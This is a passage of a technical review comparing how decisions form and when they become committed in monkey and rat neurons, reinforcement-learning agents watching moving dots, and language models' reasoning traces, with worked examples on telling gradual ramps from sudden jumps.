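A reversal in the decoded variable is better evidence of deliberation than of integration, because it need not be a response to new evidence. The variable picks up any activity that predicts the choice, and accumulated evidence is only one possible source. Peixoto and colleagues found that, among trials with the same motion strength and direction, random variation in the dots did not explain the fluctuations in the decision variable, even during changes of mind. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision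 evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) showed in behaviour that subjects sometimes reverse a choice after the evidence has ended. Most of these reversals followed slow initial responses.

The number of reversals also depends on where researchers record and how they count. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, putative changes of mind were common in the anterior dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, and rare in the frontal orienting fields, a region of cortex. A crossing counted only if the estimate stayed on each side for at least 50 milliseconds and exceeded a magnitude of 2. Kiani and colleagues found that reversals appeared to become rarer late in the motion period, but that this decline shrank or vanished when they required the sign to persist for longer. Reversal counts decoded from a layer of an artificial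 network should likewise depend on the layer and the counting rule.

### Recurrent agents that watch moving dots

The closest artificial counterpart to the monkey experiments comes from Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents to judge videos of moving dots. At each step, the agent received the four latest frames and chose "left", "right" or "wait". A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing. Answering before or after the motion lost the agent 0.1 points according to the paper's task description, but the methods section lists this as a gain of 0.1. The agent was not explicitly rewarded for adding up evidence or for watching for a particular length of time.

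The frames first pass through 64 *convolutional* units. Each applies a small pattern detector across the whole image and sums the results into one number. These numbers, along with signals about the task and the agent's last action and reward, feed into 128 recurrent LSTM (long short-term memory) units, whose learned gates control what they store, discard and pass on. One of the network's two outputs chooses the action, and the other estimates future reward, which helps with training. In one version, the network ran for three ticks per video frame so that the researchers could follow its activity in finer detail.

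Ten trained agents averaged 93.3% correct. For comparison, Wispinski and colleagues built a model by hand and gave it an exact description of leftward and rightward motion. It was correct 80.3% of the time with one time step of motion, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. Because the agents were more accurate than this, the researchers concluded that the agents combined several samples.

Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because the hand-built model had to use whichever step it was given, while an agent that can wait may wait for an unusually clear one. Suppose each sample is a random number with a mean of 0.84 in favour of the correct option and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single sample is right 80% of the time. An agent that ignores every sample between −2 and +2, then answers with the sign of the first one outside that range, takes 8 steps on average and is right 98%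 of the time without adding any samples together. Accuracy above 80.3% therefore rules out an agent that uses one step at random, but not extrema detection.

The internal activity provides better evidence. In 75% of the convolutional units, activity varied with the strength of the motion at that moment, as in the monkey's area MT. These units receive only four frames, so they could not have summed motion over a longer period. In 72.9% of the recurrent units, activity built up with a slope that depended on motion strength, as in area LIP. However, Wispinski and colleagues measured this slope only from the onset of the dots to the first full step of motion, so the percentage does not measure how long the rise lasts.

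When the activity was aligned to the response to examine the rest of the rise, some recurrent units appeared to climb gradually to a threshold level. A bound that falls over time fitted this pattern better than a fixed one. These results are averages over trials, so they don't show whether activity on a single trial ramps up gradually or jumps.

### Changes of mind in the agents

Wispinski and colleagues followed single trials by training a classifier on the recurrent units of one representative agent. They trained it only on the step at which the agent responded, then applied it to all the other steps. The decoded variable already averaged 2.2 when the dots appeared, so they used 2.2 instead of 0 as the dividing line. They counted a change of mind only if the variable was at least 10 units past this line, on the side opposite the final choice, for at least four steps. By this measure, changes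 of mind were more common on hard trials and corrected errors more often than they introduced them, as in the monkeys.

These criteria are less strict than their scale suggests. A reading of 12.2 should mean odds of about 200,000 to 1, but the agent reversed from such readings often enough for the researchers to study the reversals. The classifier had learned from activity at the moment of response, and its readings at earlier moments were evidently not accurate probabilities. A noisy decoder could also produce the same regularities. A test like the one on monkeys would help, in which experimenters stop the dots at chosen values of the decision variable and see what the agent chooses.

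In a second set of agents, reversals could be seen without a decoder. These agents controlled a simulated two-joint arm and answered by touching a target, so a change of mind could appear as a bend in the arm's path. Thirteen people performed a similar task. Both the people and the agents changed direction more often on hard trials, and more often to correct an error than to make one. The difference between corrections and new errors was clear in the people but only just statistically significant in the agents (p = 0.048 on a one-tailed test).

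The agents also traded speed for accuracy, to a degree that depended on the *discount factor*, γ. This training setting makes a reward n steps away worth γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, waiting 10 more steps reduces a reward to 90% of its value, so an agent that would be right 80% of the time now gains by waiting only if its accuracy would rise above 88%. With γ = 0.95, the reward falls to 60% of its value, and even perfect accuracy would not justify the wait. In the experiment, agents with a higher γ answered more slowly and more accurately, as if they had a higher bound. Each agent's γ was fixed during training, whereas people can shift the balance between speed and accuracy when told to.

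### Removing recurrence or noise

Wispinski and colleagues trained two more groups of nine agents to find out what integration depends on. In the first group, they replaced the recurrent units with an ordinary layer that has no memory. These agents learned faster than the recurrent agents and exceeded 80.3% accuracy, and their choices and response times depended on motion strength in a similar way. But activity in the new layer changed only in the last time step instead of building up before a response, which suggests that the agents waited for one extreme sample.

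These agents retained nothing beyond their four frames, so they could not have integrated evidence for longer. The informative results are that they performed well anyway and that their lack of longer integration was visible only in the internal recordings.

The second group kept the recurrent units but saw only perfectly coherent motion during training. When tested on the usual mixture of easy and hard trials, they averaged about 80.3%, no better than the hand-built model with a single step. One sample is enough when the motion is clear, and waiting only reduces the reward, so these agents had no reason to learn to combine samples. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that noise in the environment is necessary for integration to emerge reliably. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for recurrence because it rests on accuracy, and agents that had never seen noisy dots might do badly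 on them for other reasons.

### Deciding when to leave

An earlier paper, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), looked for similar activity in a richer task. It placed agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches of reward. The reward in a patch shrank by about 1% with every step the agent spent there, and entering the other patch restored that one to its full value. The agent had to decide when to leave one patch for the other. If future rewards count in full, the best rule is to leave when the patch's reward rate falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

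The agents left after 122 steps on average, when a patch was yielding about 30% of its initial reward. They stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, as animals do. They stayed about 16 steps longer than they would have under the best rule, but the discounting of future rewards explained almost all of this gap.

The researchers then examined the recurrent units of one trained agent. On visits that ended early, activity in some units rose more steeply after the agent entered the patch than on longer visits, but reached a similar level by the time the agent left. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys behave similarly. When the patches were farther apart, activity had to rise higher before departure in both the agent and the monkeys. The slope also became shallower in the monkeys but did not change significantly in the agent.

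This resembles a decision variable approaching a bound, but Wispinski and colleagues caution that the agents may not have used an accumulation mechanism. Each patch darkened as its reward declined, so an agent could have decided when to leave from the current colour alone, without adding up earlier observations. The dot task is more informative because no single frame reliably contains the answer.

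### Build-up as a training objective

In both of these experiments, build-up emerged in agents that learned from reward. Developers can also train for it directly. Subaharan (2026), in *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, added a second term to the usual training objective:

L = L_RL + 2 · E[(pₜ − zₜ)²]

The first term, L_RL, rewards success at the task. In the second, pₜ is the agent's probability of acting at time t, and zₜ is a separately computed signal that follows the input slowly and resists sudden reversals. The second term penalises the agent when pₜ departs from zₜ, even if the departure would earn more reward.

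Subaharan tested this in three small environments, each with one input signal and a choice between acting and not acting. In one, the signal fluctuated and then drifted upwards. With the added term, the agent's probability of acting crossed 50% an average of 1.63 times per episode, down from 5.35 without it. In another, the signal rose steadily and the agent earned a reward only by acting within a certain window. The ordinary agent's probability of acting stayed low and nearly flat, but it rose gradually when the term was added.

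The network had no memory, so that gradual rise could not have come from summing past evidence, even though it looks like accumulation. The network's output depended only on the current input, and its probability of acting rose because the input did. A recurrent network trained with a similar objective might build up activity internally too. Someone who finds build-up in an agent would therefore need to know how developers trained it before concluding, as Wispinski and colleagues do for the dot task, that the agent learned to integrate evidence because noise made integration worthwhile.

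## Telling a gradual rise from a sudden jump

The gradual rise in LIP, and in the agents that watched moving dots, is an average over trials and may hide sudden jumps in individual trials. The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because a jump gives almost no warning of a decision, unlike a gradual rise.

### How jumps average into a ramp

Suppose an observer measures the probability that an agent gives to its eventual answer, once at the start and again after each of ten steps. In every run the probability begins at 0.2, jumps to 0.95 at one of the steps, and stays there. The jump is equally likely to come at any step, so after k steps a fraction k/10 of the runs have jumped and the mean is

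0.2 + 0.75 · k/10

This is a straight line from 0.2 to 0.95. An agent that gained exactly 0.075 at every step of every run would produce the same line.

The variance across runs distinguishes a gradual rise from a sudden jump. Runs that all climb evenly are identical, so their variance is zero at every step. When the runs jump, the variance after k steps is 0.75² · (k/10) · (1 − k/10), which peaks at k = 5.

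| Steps completed | Mean (both cases) | Standard deviation, jumps | Standard deviation, even climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Drift-diffusion gives a third pattern, in which the variance grows in proportion to time until the bounds begin to limit it.

An observer can learn even more from the individual values than from their variance. After five steps, half of the jumping runs are at 0.2, half are at 0.95, and none is near the mean of 0.575. But this only helps if the observer can measure a single run accurately, which neuroscientists who recorded one neuron at a time could not do.

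### Steps in single neurons

A neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second produces an average of one spike in a 50-millisecond window, and often none or two. These are too few spikes to show whether its underlying rate ramped or jumped on a given trial. *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) therefore tests which of two models makes the recorded spikes more probable. In the ramping model, a neuron's hidden firing rate follows a drift-diffusion process until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at a neutral level and jumps once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. The motion on the screen affects the timing and direction of the jump.

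The stepping model scored better than the ramping model for 31 of 40 LIP neurons, all of which clearly distinguished the two choices and had average activity that ramped. Where the evidence was strong, it favoured stepping for 25 neurons and ramping for 6. The stepping model also better predicted the variance across trials, which the ramping model predicted worse than a constant would have. Although neither model was given the monkey's choices, the direction of the inferred step predicted the choice better than the neuron's spike count did.

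When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials at the inferred steps, the average firing rate changed abruptly. They acknowledged that this could not rule out ramping. Finding the best place for a jump in each noisy trace, then lining up the traces at those places, tends to produce an apparent jump in the average.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, argued that the steps fitted neither of their possible roles in a decision. If a step marked the end of the decision, then when monkeys answer in their own time, activity on slow trials should stay at the neutral level until just before the response, but it rises well before then. If instead each neuron stepped at its own moment while the monkey deliberated, later evidence should affect a neuron less and less, because the neuron is increasingly likely to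 have stepped already. But in other experiments, where monkeys watched a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence, LIP neurons responded to each shape with a graded change in firing, and the changes did not shrink for later shapes.

Shadlen and colleagues' other main objection was that the ramping model had to start every ramp at the same time, whereas the stepping model could place its step at any time. The motion lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey was no more accurate on the longer trials, so it was probably using only part of the motion. They estimated that it integrated for between 70 and 310 milliseconds, perhaps starting at a different moment on each trial. A short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks more like a step than like a long ramp with a fixed start.

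### How a comparison can favour the wrong model

Zylberberg and Shadlen traced part of the result to the fact that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. When the evidence pointed away from a neuron's target, the modelled rate could fall close to zero, and the model then predicted almost no spikes for the rest of the trial. Real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second in this situation, so every late spike counted heavily against the ramping model, even if the rate had changed gradually.

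They demonstrated the problem on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. When they generated spikes from the ramping model, the comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the simulated data sets. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates. The underlying process was still ramping, but the comparison now strongly favoured stepping.

A model comparison only shows which candidate fits better. If both are wrong, one may fit better because of a feature unrelated to the question being tested. The original simulations did not reveal this problem because they came from the same flawed ramping model, and so lacked the late spikes that real neurons produce.

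*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* later made both models more flexible. It first allowed for more realistic variability in the spikes, and stepping was still the better fit for more neurons. It then extended the ramping model, and its title attributes LIP responses to both kinds of dynamics. Dopamine signals recorded before self-timed movements are similarly ambiguous. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a ramp was the best fit for about half of the single trials and a step for about half, although other analyses in the same paper pointed to slow ramps.

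### Recording many neurons at once

Recording many neurons at once could supply information that was missing from one neuron's spikes and that better models therefore could not recover. With many neurons, researchers can average across neurons within a trial instead of across trials. In a 50-millisecond window, the estimate of a single neuron's rate might be 20 spikes per second, give or take 20. Averaging 25 such neurons reduces the error to about 4 spikes per second if their noise is independent.

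The neurons must also have similar functions, or the average will mix different signals. According to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, this was a particular obstacle in LIP because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are not grouped together there. A probe has to record many neurons to find enough that respond to the same part.

Steinemann and colleagues used such probes in eight sessions with two monkeys. They combined the activity of all the recorded neurons into a single number at each moment and tried several ways of weighting the neurons. One set of weights came from fitting the activity to straight ramps, which could bias the result toward ramps, but a plain average of the neurons whose response fields covered one target, with no fitted weights, gave similar traces. On single trials the signal wandered up and down instead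 of climbing steadily, and traces from different trials drifted apart.

Diffusion predicts that the variance grows steadily and that the correlation between the values at times s and t, counted from the start of accumulation with s earlier than t, is √(s/t). For example, the correlation should be 0.71 between 100 and 200 milliseconds and 0.82 between 200 and 300. Steinemann and colleagues tested both predictions on 5,927 trials with weak or no coherent motion. The variance grew with time, though more slowly towards the end, as expected with a bound. After allowing for smoothing and for noise from other sources, the researchers found correlations close to the predicted values.

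These two statistics cannot rule out jumps on their own. In the worked example, the variance fell back to zero because every jump went up. But a signal that jumps up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability and at a uniformly random time, has exactly the same variances and correlations as diffusion. The case against jumps therefore depends more on the traces themselves, which kept wandering instead of moving between a few fixed levels.

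A comparison with another brain area supports this reading. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Averaged over trials, activity in the two areas looks much alike, apart from a large burst in the colliculus just before the eyes move. On single trials, LIP showed drift-diffusion while the colliculus showed bursts, so the recordings could evidently reveal abrupt events where they occurred.

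Steinemann and colleagues also linked the wandering to behaviour. They took trials with weak motion on which the monkey needed at least 670 milliseconds to respond, and examined the signal between 200 and 550 milliseconds. Among trials with the same motion strength and direction, a higher value predicted a choice of the neurons' target and a faster response, and the prediction improved with time. The value at 550 milliseconds also accounted for much of the link between earlier values and behaviour, as expected of a running total, since each later value includes the evidence already added.

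One of the paper's reviewers wrote that the recordings settle the debate "rather compellingly". They do settle it for the population, but Latimer and colleagues had pointed out that individual neurons could step at different times within one trial while their sum ramped. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a modelling study, also discusses this possibility. The graded responses to shapes are evidence against it. Still, the population signal matters more for judging whether a decision forms gradually, because it is the signal that predicts the choice.

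### The path of a reasoning model's answers

The same question arises for a reasoning model, whose preference for an answer might build up over a chain of thought or appear all at once. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measured how the probabilities of all possible answers change along a single trace. They stopped the trace every 16 tokens, had the model finish its reasoning 16 times from each stop, and counted how often each answer came up. A 240-token trace requires 256 continuations.

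This differs from forced answering because the model can keep reasoning, so the result is a forecast of its final answer, which may differ from what it would say if interrupted. Each forecast already averages over everything the model might write next. For a given question, the probability of a given answer should therefore stay level on average across traces, and it will appear to rise only when researchers select the traces that ended in that answer.

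Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe each trace in four respects:

- *Exploration* is the effective number of answers still in contention, exp(H), where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the answer probabilities. Two equally likely answers give 2, and near-certainty gives a value close to 1.
- *Revision* counts how often the leading answer changes and how often an earlier leader returns.
- *Motion* measures how far the probabilities move between checkpoints. Each movement J is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the answers' probabilities. Comparing the distance from start to finish with the sum of all the movements shows how direct the path was.
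- *Commitment* is the first checkpoint from which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end.

Another measure of motion bears directly on ramps and jumps:

PR = (ΣJ)² / (K ΣJ²)

Here K is the number of movements. In the worked example, with only two possible answers, a run that jumps has one movement of 0.75 and nine of zero, so its PR is 0.75² / (10 × 0.75²) = 0.1. A run with ten equal movements of 0.075 has a PR of 1. Because PR is computed separately for each trace, averaging across traces cannot make a jump look like a ramp.

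Sampling noise can raise PR, however, because with 16 continuations per checkpoint, the estimated probabilities vary even when the true ones don't. In the jumping run, this noise alone would raise PR from 0.1 to about a third. Values from real traces therefore need to be compared with values from simulated jumps and ramps that contain the same amount of noise.

Many researchers track only the entropy of the answers, which loses information in a different way. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove this with two possible answers, A and B. A trace that stays at 90% for A and 10% for B has the same entropy at every point as one that stays at 10% for A and 90% for B. By the same reasoning, a trace could flip from the first state to the second while its entropy curve remained flat. The problem also arose in practice, where two models' traces on the same question could have similar entropy curves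 but different leading answers.

The measures were applied to sixteen open-weight models with at most 34 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Models with similar accuracy reached their correct answers in different ways. Some mostly favoured the right answer throughout, while others more often switched to it from a wrong one. On every measure, traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages did across models or tasks, so a model has no single characteristic path. Models tuned to follow instructions considered fewer answers, switched less and committed earlier than their untuned versions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, broadened the range of answers and delayed commitment.

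Movement was most concentrated in the most accurate combinations of model and task, and more evenly spread in those with the shortest chains of thought. This is partly because PR cannot fall below 1/K, where K is the number of movements. The short traces averaged 56 tokens, which allows about four movements and a minimum PR of 0.25. The accurate group averaged 240 tokens, which allows 15 movements and a minimum of 0.07. A single jump would therefore look more gradual in a short trace than in a long one.

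### One large jump or gradual sharpening

Two other papers from 2026 give opposite descriptions of how a preference forms, although both used forced answering and the results below come from the same model, gpt-oss-20b. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the model's confidence after each sentence of its reasoning. Across 3,119 traces, the largest increase in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On a set of mathematics problems, confidence was usually close to either its starting level or its final one. They conclude that a single sentence usually takes the model to its final answer.

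Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed 1,276 decisions about which way to move in a grid world. They describe the model as settling on a move gradually. The mean probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next measurement fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last tenth.

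Averaging alone could produce that smooth rise. If each decision jumped once, at a different point in the reasoning, the mean over 1,276 decisions would climb just as the straight line did in the worked example. The rate of switches is also an average, so it would fall smoothly even if each decision abruptly stopped switching at a different time.

Okcu and colleagues also found that the preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. Six switches could mean that the model was firmly persuaded of one move after another. They could also mean that it had no real preference until one late jump, because tiny fluctuations can change which move leads when all four are almost equally likely. The sizes of the shifts in probability within each decision would distinguish these cases, but neither the mean curve nor the number of switches shows them.

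The single-jump result doesn't have this problem, because Scalena and colleagues calculated the ratio within each trace. However, they excluded many traces, keeping only those where the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The finding therefore doesn't cover decisions that were nearly made at the start, whereas the grid-world averages had no such filter. The filter doesn't by itself produce a jump, because a trace with fifty increases of 0.01 would also have passed.

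Even a trace of pure noise has a largest increase, and Scalena and colleagues did not compare their ratio with what chance would produce. If the changes in a trace of 30 sentences were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest would typically exceed the second largest by only about a quarter. A ratio of 4.6 is far above that, so picking the largest step is unlikely to explain the whole result. But a gradual process measured on the same scale would be a fairer comparison than independent noise, which is easy to rule out.

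That scale matters because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. A steady rise in log odds, the quantity the drift-diffusion model adds up, can therefore look like a jump in probability. Suppose the log odds of an answer climb by 4 with each sentence, from −10 to +10. The probability then goes from 0.12 to 0.88 in one sentence, an increase 6.5 times as large as the next largest, which is 0.12. This compression could explain a sharp transition only if the rise took a few sentences, since the same climb spread over 30 sentences would have no dominant step.

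The evidence for abrupt change is therefore stronger than the evidence for gradual change, at least for the mathematics problems, because it comes from individual traces. The grid-world averages are compatible with either a gradual rise or a sudden jump. Calculating PR for each grid-world decision, and comparing it with the PR of simulated ramps and jumps of the same length and noise, would show whether the two tasks really differ.

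## Dating the moment of commitment and checking the date

A preference can rise sharply and still be open to change. Commitment also requires that further evidence no longer matters, so anyone who proposes a date for it should be able to show that evidence affected the choice before that date but not after. Neuroscientists have done this in rats. Researchers who study language models have proposed several ways to date commitment but have seldom checked the dates so directly.

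### Two phases in the rat brain

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained rats to hold their noses in a port while clicks played at random times from speakers on the left and right. The rats then earned water by turning to the side that had played more clicks. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second, at about 40 per second in total, and the expected split between the two sides ranged from 39:1 on the easiest trials to 26:14 on the hardest. The rats had to wait until the clicks ended to turn, so their movements did not reveal when they had decided.

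The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum in 12 rats, with an average of about 320 neurons per probe. They then trained a neural network to find a few variables, z, that could reproduce the spikes of all the neurons, and a rule for how those variables change:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

Here u is the click input at a given moment, and it is 0 between clicks. F(z, 0) therefore describes how the activity changes on its own, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is what a click adds. The gaps between clicks make it possible to separate the two.

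Two variables were enough to describe the activity. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change. Later, the clicks had little effect, and the network's own dynamics moved the activity in a different direction. The method did not require this switch. Luo and colleagues also fitted a version that allowed only the dynamics proposed by three earlier theories, and it explained the data less well.

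They suspected that the switch was the moment of commitment. To date it on individual trials, they built a simpler model, adding one feature to a drift-diffusion model. Each neuron's firing rate depends on the decision variable, now a single number z, multiplied by a weight that changes when z reaches a bound. A neuron whose weight is the same before and after z reaches the bound produces a ramp, while one whose weight is zero until then produces a step, so the model accounts for both patterns in the same population. Because all the neurons' weights change at the same moment, recording many neurons at once makes that moment much easier to locate.

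For each trial, the model gives the probability that z has already reached a bound. The *neurally inferred time of commitment* is the time at which this probability exceeds 0.8. The probability that the decision has ended differs from the probability of a particular choice, since a rat could be 95% likely to turn left and still be counting clicks.

Luo and colleagues could assign a commitment time to about 35% of trials. These times varied widely relative to the start of the clicks, the end of the clicks and the rat's movement. Some came more than a second before the movement.

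### The before-and-after test

To check these times, the researchers aligned the trials to the inferred moment of commitment and estimated how much the clicks at each point before and after it influenced the choice. They used the 9,397 trials (of 55,057) that had at least 0.2 seconds of clicks both before and after that moment. Clicks before the commitment time influenced the choice, and the influence dropped abruptly to zero afterwards.

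Aligning the same data to the start of the clicks hides this drop and produces a smooth integration kernel, because the rats committed at a different moment on each trial. As predicted, the rats were also less accurate on trials without an identifiable commitment time, and such times were more common when the evidence was strong.

Luo and colleagues estimated each commitment time from the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the spikes, which could make late clicks look less influential than they were. Suppose a rat turned left although the last few clicks strongly favoured the right. A model in which clicks stop mattering at the bound will tend to date the commitment before those clicks.

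Bondy, Charlton and colleagues, in *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, largely avoided this problem. They used the same task and model but dated the commitment in each trial from the clicks and spikes, without using that trial's choice. They had, however, used choices to fit the model. They set a stricter threshold, requiring the probability of having reached a bound to rise to 0.95 and stay there until the rat moved. When they inferred commitment times from the primary motor cortex, the influence of the clicks again ended abruptly.

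The result did not hold consistently for times inferred from other regions. The model can produce a commitment time from any region with enough signal, and only the behavioural check shows which times to trust. A commitment time read from one layer of an artificial network needs the same check.

### What changes across the brain

Bondy and colleagues implanted eight probes in each of three rats and typically recorded almost 2,900 neurons in 19 regions at once. The motor cortex yielded a commitment time on 48% of trials, more than any other region, and those times were about 100 milliseconds earlier on average.

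They also trained classifiers to predict the choice from each region's activity. When they lined up the trials at the rat's movement, the predictions became steadily more accurate until the rat moved. When they lined up the same trials at the commitment time, accuracy rose until that moment and then levelled off in almost every region. The steady rise had come from averaging trials that levelled off at different times.

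Coordination between regions also changed. In five sessions, the researchers repeated 54 fixed click sequences, which let them compare trials with identical clicks and the same choice. The decision variables decoded from different regions tended to fluctuate together before commitment, and the correlations were about a third as large afterward.

This fall began about 250 milliseconds before the inferred commitment time. Bondy and colleagues suggest that it may predict an approaching commitment. The inferred time could also be late, because the threshold of 0.95 requires strong evidence that the decision has ended, but the click test is evidence against this. If the rats had committed 250 milliseconds earlier, clicks in that interval should not have influenced their choices, yet clicks had an influence until the inferred time.

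### Three dates for one trace

Observers of a language model usually date commitment from the probability of its eventual answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of the one the model finally gives changes as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
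| Change | | +0.10 | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

If commitment is defined as the largest rise, it happens at step 2. If it is defined as the last change of leader, it happens at step 4, because the eventual answer takes the lead at step 2, loses it at step 3 and regains it for good at step 4. If it is defined as the point from which the probability stays above 0.8, it happens at step 7.

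Each date has a weakness. The largest rise may not leave the answer securely ahead, and here the answer loses its lead at the next step. This date also depends on how often the observer measures. With readings only at steps 0, 4 and 8, the two rises would both be 0.35, so neither would be the largest. The last change of leader is sensitive to small errors when the answers are close. If the reading at step 3 had been 0.51 instead of 0.48, the date would have moved from step 4 to step 2. The third date depends on an arbitrary threshold, and would be step 6 with a threshold of 0.75 and step 8 with 0.85.

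The three definitions agree when the preference forms in a single jump. If the probability went from 0.20 to 0.95 at step 2 and stayed there, all three dates would be step 2. A wide spread between the dates therefore suggests that the preference formed gradually or wavered, so a single date describes it poorly.

An observer can determine these dates only after the run ends, because a later step might bring a larger rise or a new leader. The dates also describe only the preference. Even at step 8, when the answer leads by 0.90 to 0.10, strong new evidence might still reverse it.

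### An exact definition for a fixed set of answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, combine a lead of a certain size with the last change of leader. At each token, they calculate how likely the model would be to continue immediately with each possible verdict, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, the decision variable is

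δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the probability of continuing with "yes" is 0.04 and that of continuing with "no" is 0.005, then "yes" is 8 times as likely and δ is 2.08. The model would most probably write something else next, but if it writes one of the two verdicts, the probability of "yes" is 0.89.

Commitment is the first point at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 on this scale (a probability of 0.88) and after which it keeps the lead until the answer is readable in the text. In the trace above, this would be step 8. If the required lead were close to zero, commitment would instead be at step 4, where the leader last changes.

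The calculation needs no trained probe, and it avoids a flaw in a simpler method, which is to restart the model partway through its response and see whether it reaches the same answer. A model that always picks the most likely next token will reproduce the rest of its response exactly from any starting point, so under that test every response would count as committed from the first token.

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model. In the main task, the model wrote a five-line response ending with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. The verdict became readable after 43 tokens on average, and the preference had settled 17 tokens earlier. In another task, the model compared the sums of two pairs of numbers to decide whether the first was larger. The verdict became readable after 37 tokens, and the preference had settled 31 tokens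 earlier, almost at the start of the response.

The model was right on 84% of these comparisons, and the measure tracked the answer the model was going to give, even when that answer was wrong. In eight of the wrong responses, the preference for the wrong answer settled an average of 19 tokens before the verdict.

The size of the lead depends partly on the response format, because a longer template leaves more tokens to write after the preference has settled. In a stricter replication where the verdict was always cleanly readable, the leads were shorter but still positive. The result also depends on which wordings of each answer the researchers include. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether new evidence could still change the answer after the preference had settled, and they say their results do not show that the remaining text is irrelevant.

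### The commitment boundary in written reasoning

Scalena and colleagues, who found the single large jumps in confidence on mathematics problems, force an answer after each sentence and measure confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. They date commitment to the sentence that brings the largest increase in confidence, the *commitment boundary*.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on four benchmarks: two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. On every trace, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels, so the largest rise usually marked a lasting change. The definitions disagree so much on the invented trace above because its largest rise is only 1.2 times its second largest, while the typical ratio for gpt-oss-20b is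 4.6.

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Across benchmarks, the gemma model typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were common both before and after the boundary, so wording was a poor guide to where a sentence fell. The reasoning before the boundary was often real exploration, however. In many traces from the easier mathematics set, gpt-oss-20b reached at least one confident answer that it later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as the others, at 688 tokens against 306.

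These positions describe only the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, which were for questions the model got wrong when it answered without reasoning. If the model would have given the same answer before writing anything, the natural date for its commitment is zero. Including such traces would probably have moved the average boundary earlier.

They also discarded traces in which two different answers began with the same token. If the final answer is 49 but the model is leaning towards 420 partway through, both may begin with the token "4", and the measured probability would make the model look committed to 49. This removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of the gemma model's traces on the harder mathematics set, so its dates on those problems come from fewer than half of its eligible traces.

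### Corrupting the text before and after

Scalena and colleagues then checked whether the text before the boundary affects the answer more than the text after it. They took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the harder mathematics problems and shifted a random share of its numbers up or down by 1 to 5. They then forced an answer from the altered text and recorded whether it matched the original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived, changes before the boundary | Answer survived, changes after the boundary |
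|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions differed in more than where the text was changed. When the researchers altered the later text, they left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still draw on a correct derivation. When they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary, including any passage where the model might have repeated the correct figures. This may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would keep both parts of the text in both conditions.

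The later text also had some influence. When half of its numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs. In the rats, by contrast, the influence of the clicks fell to zero.

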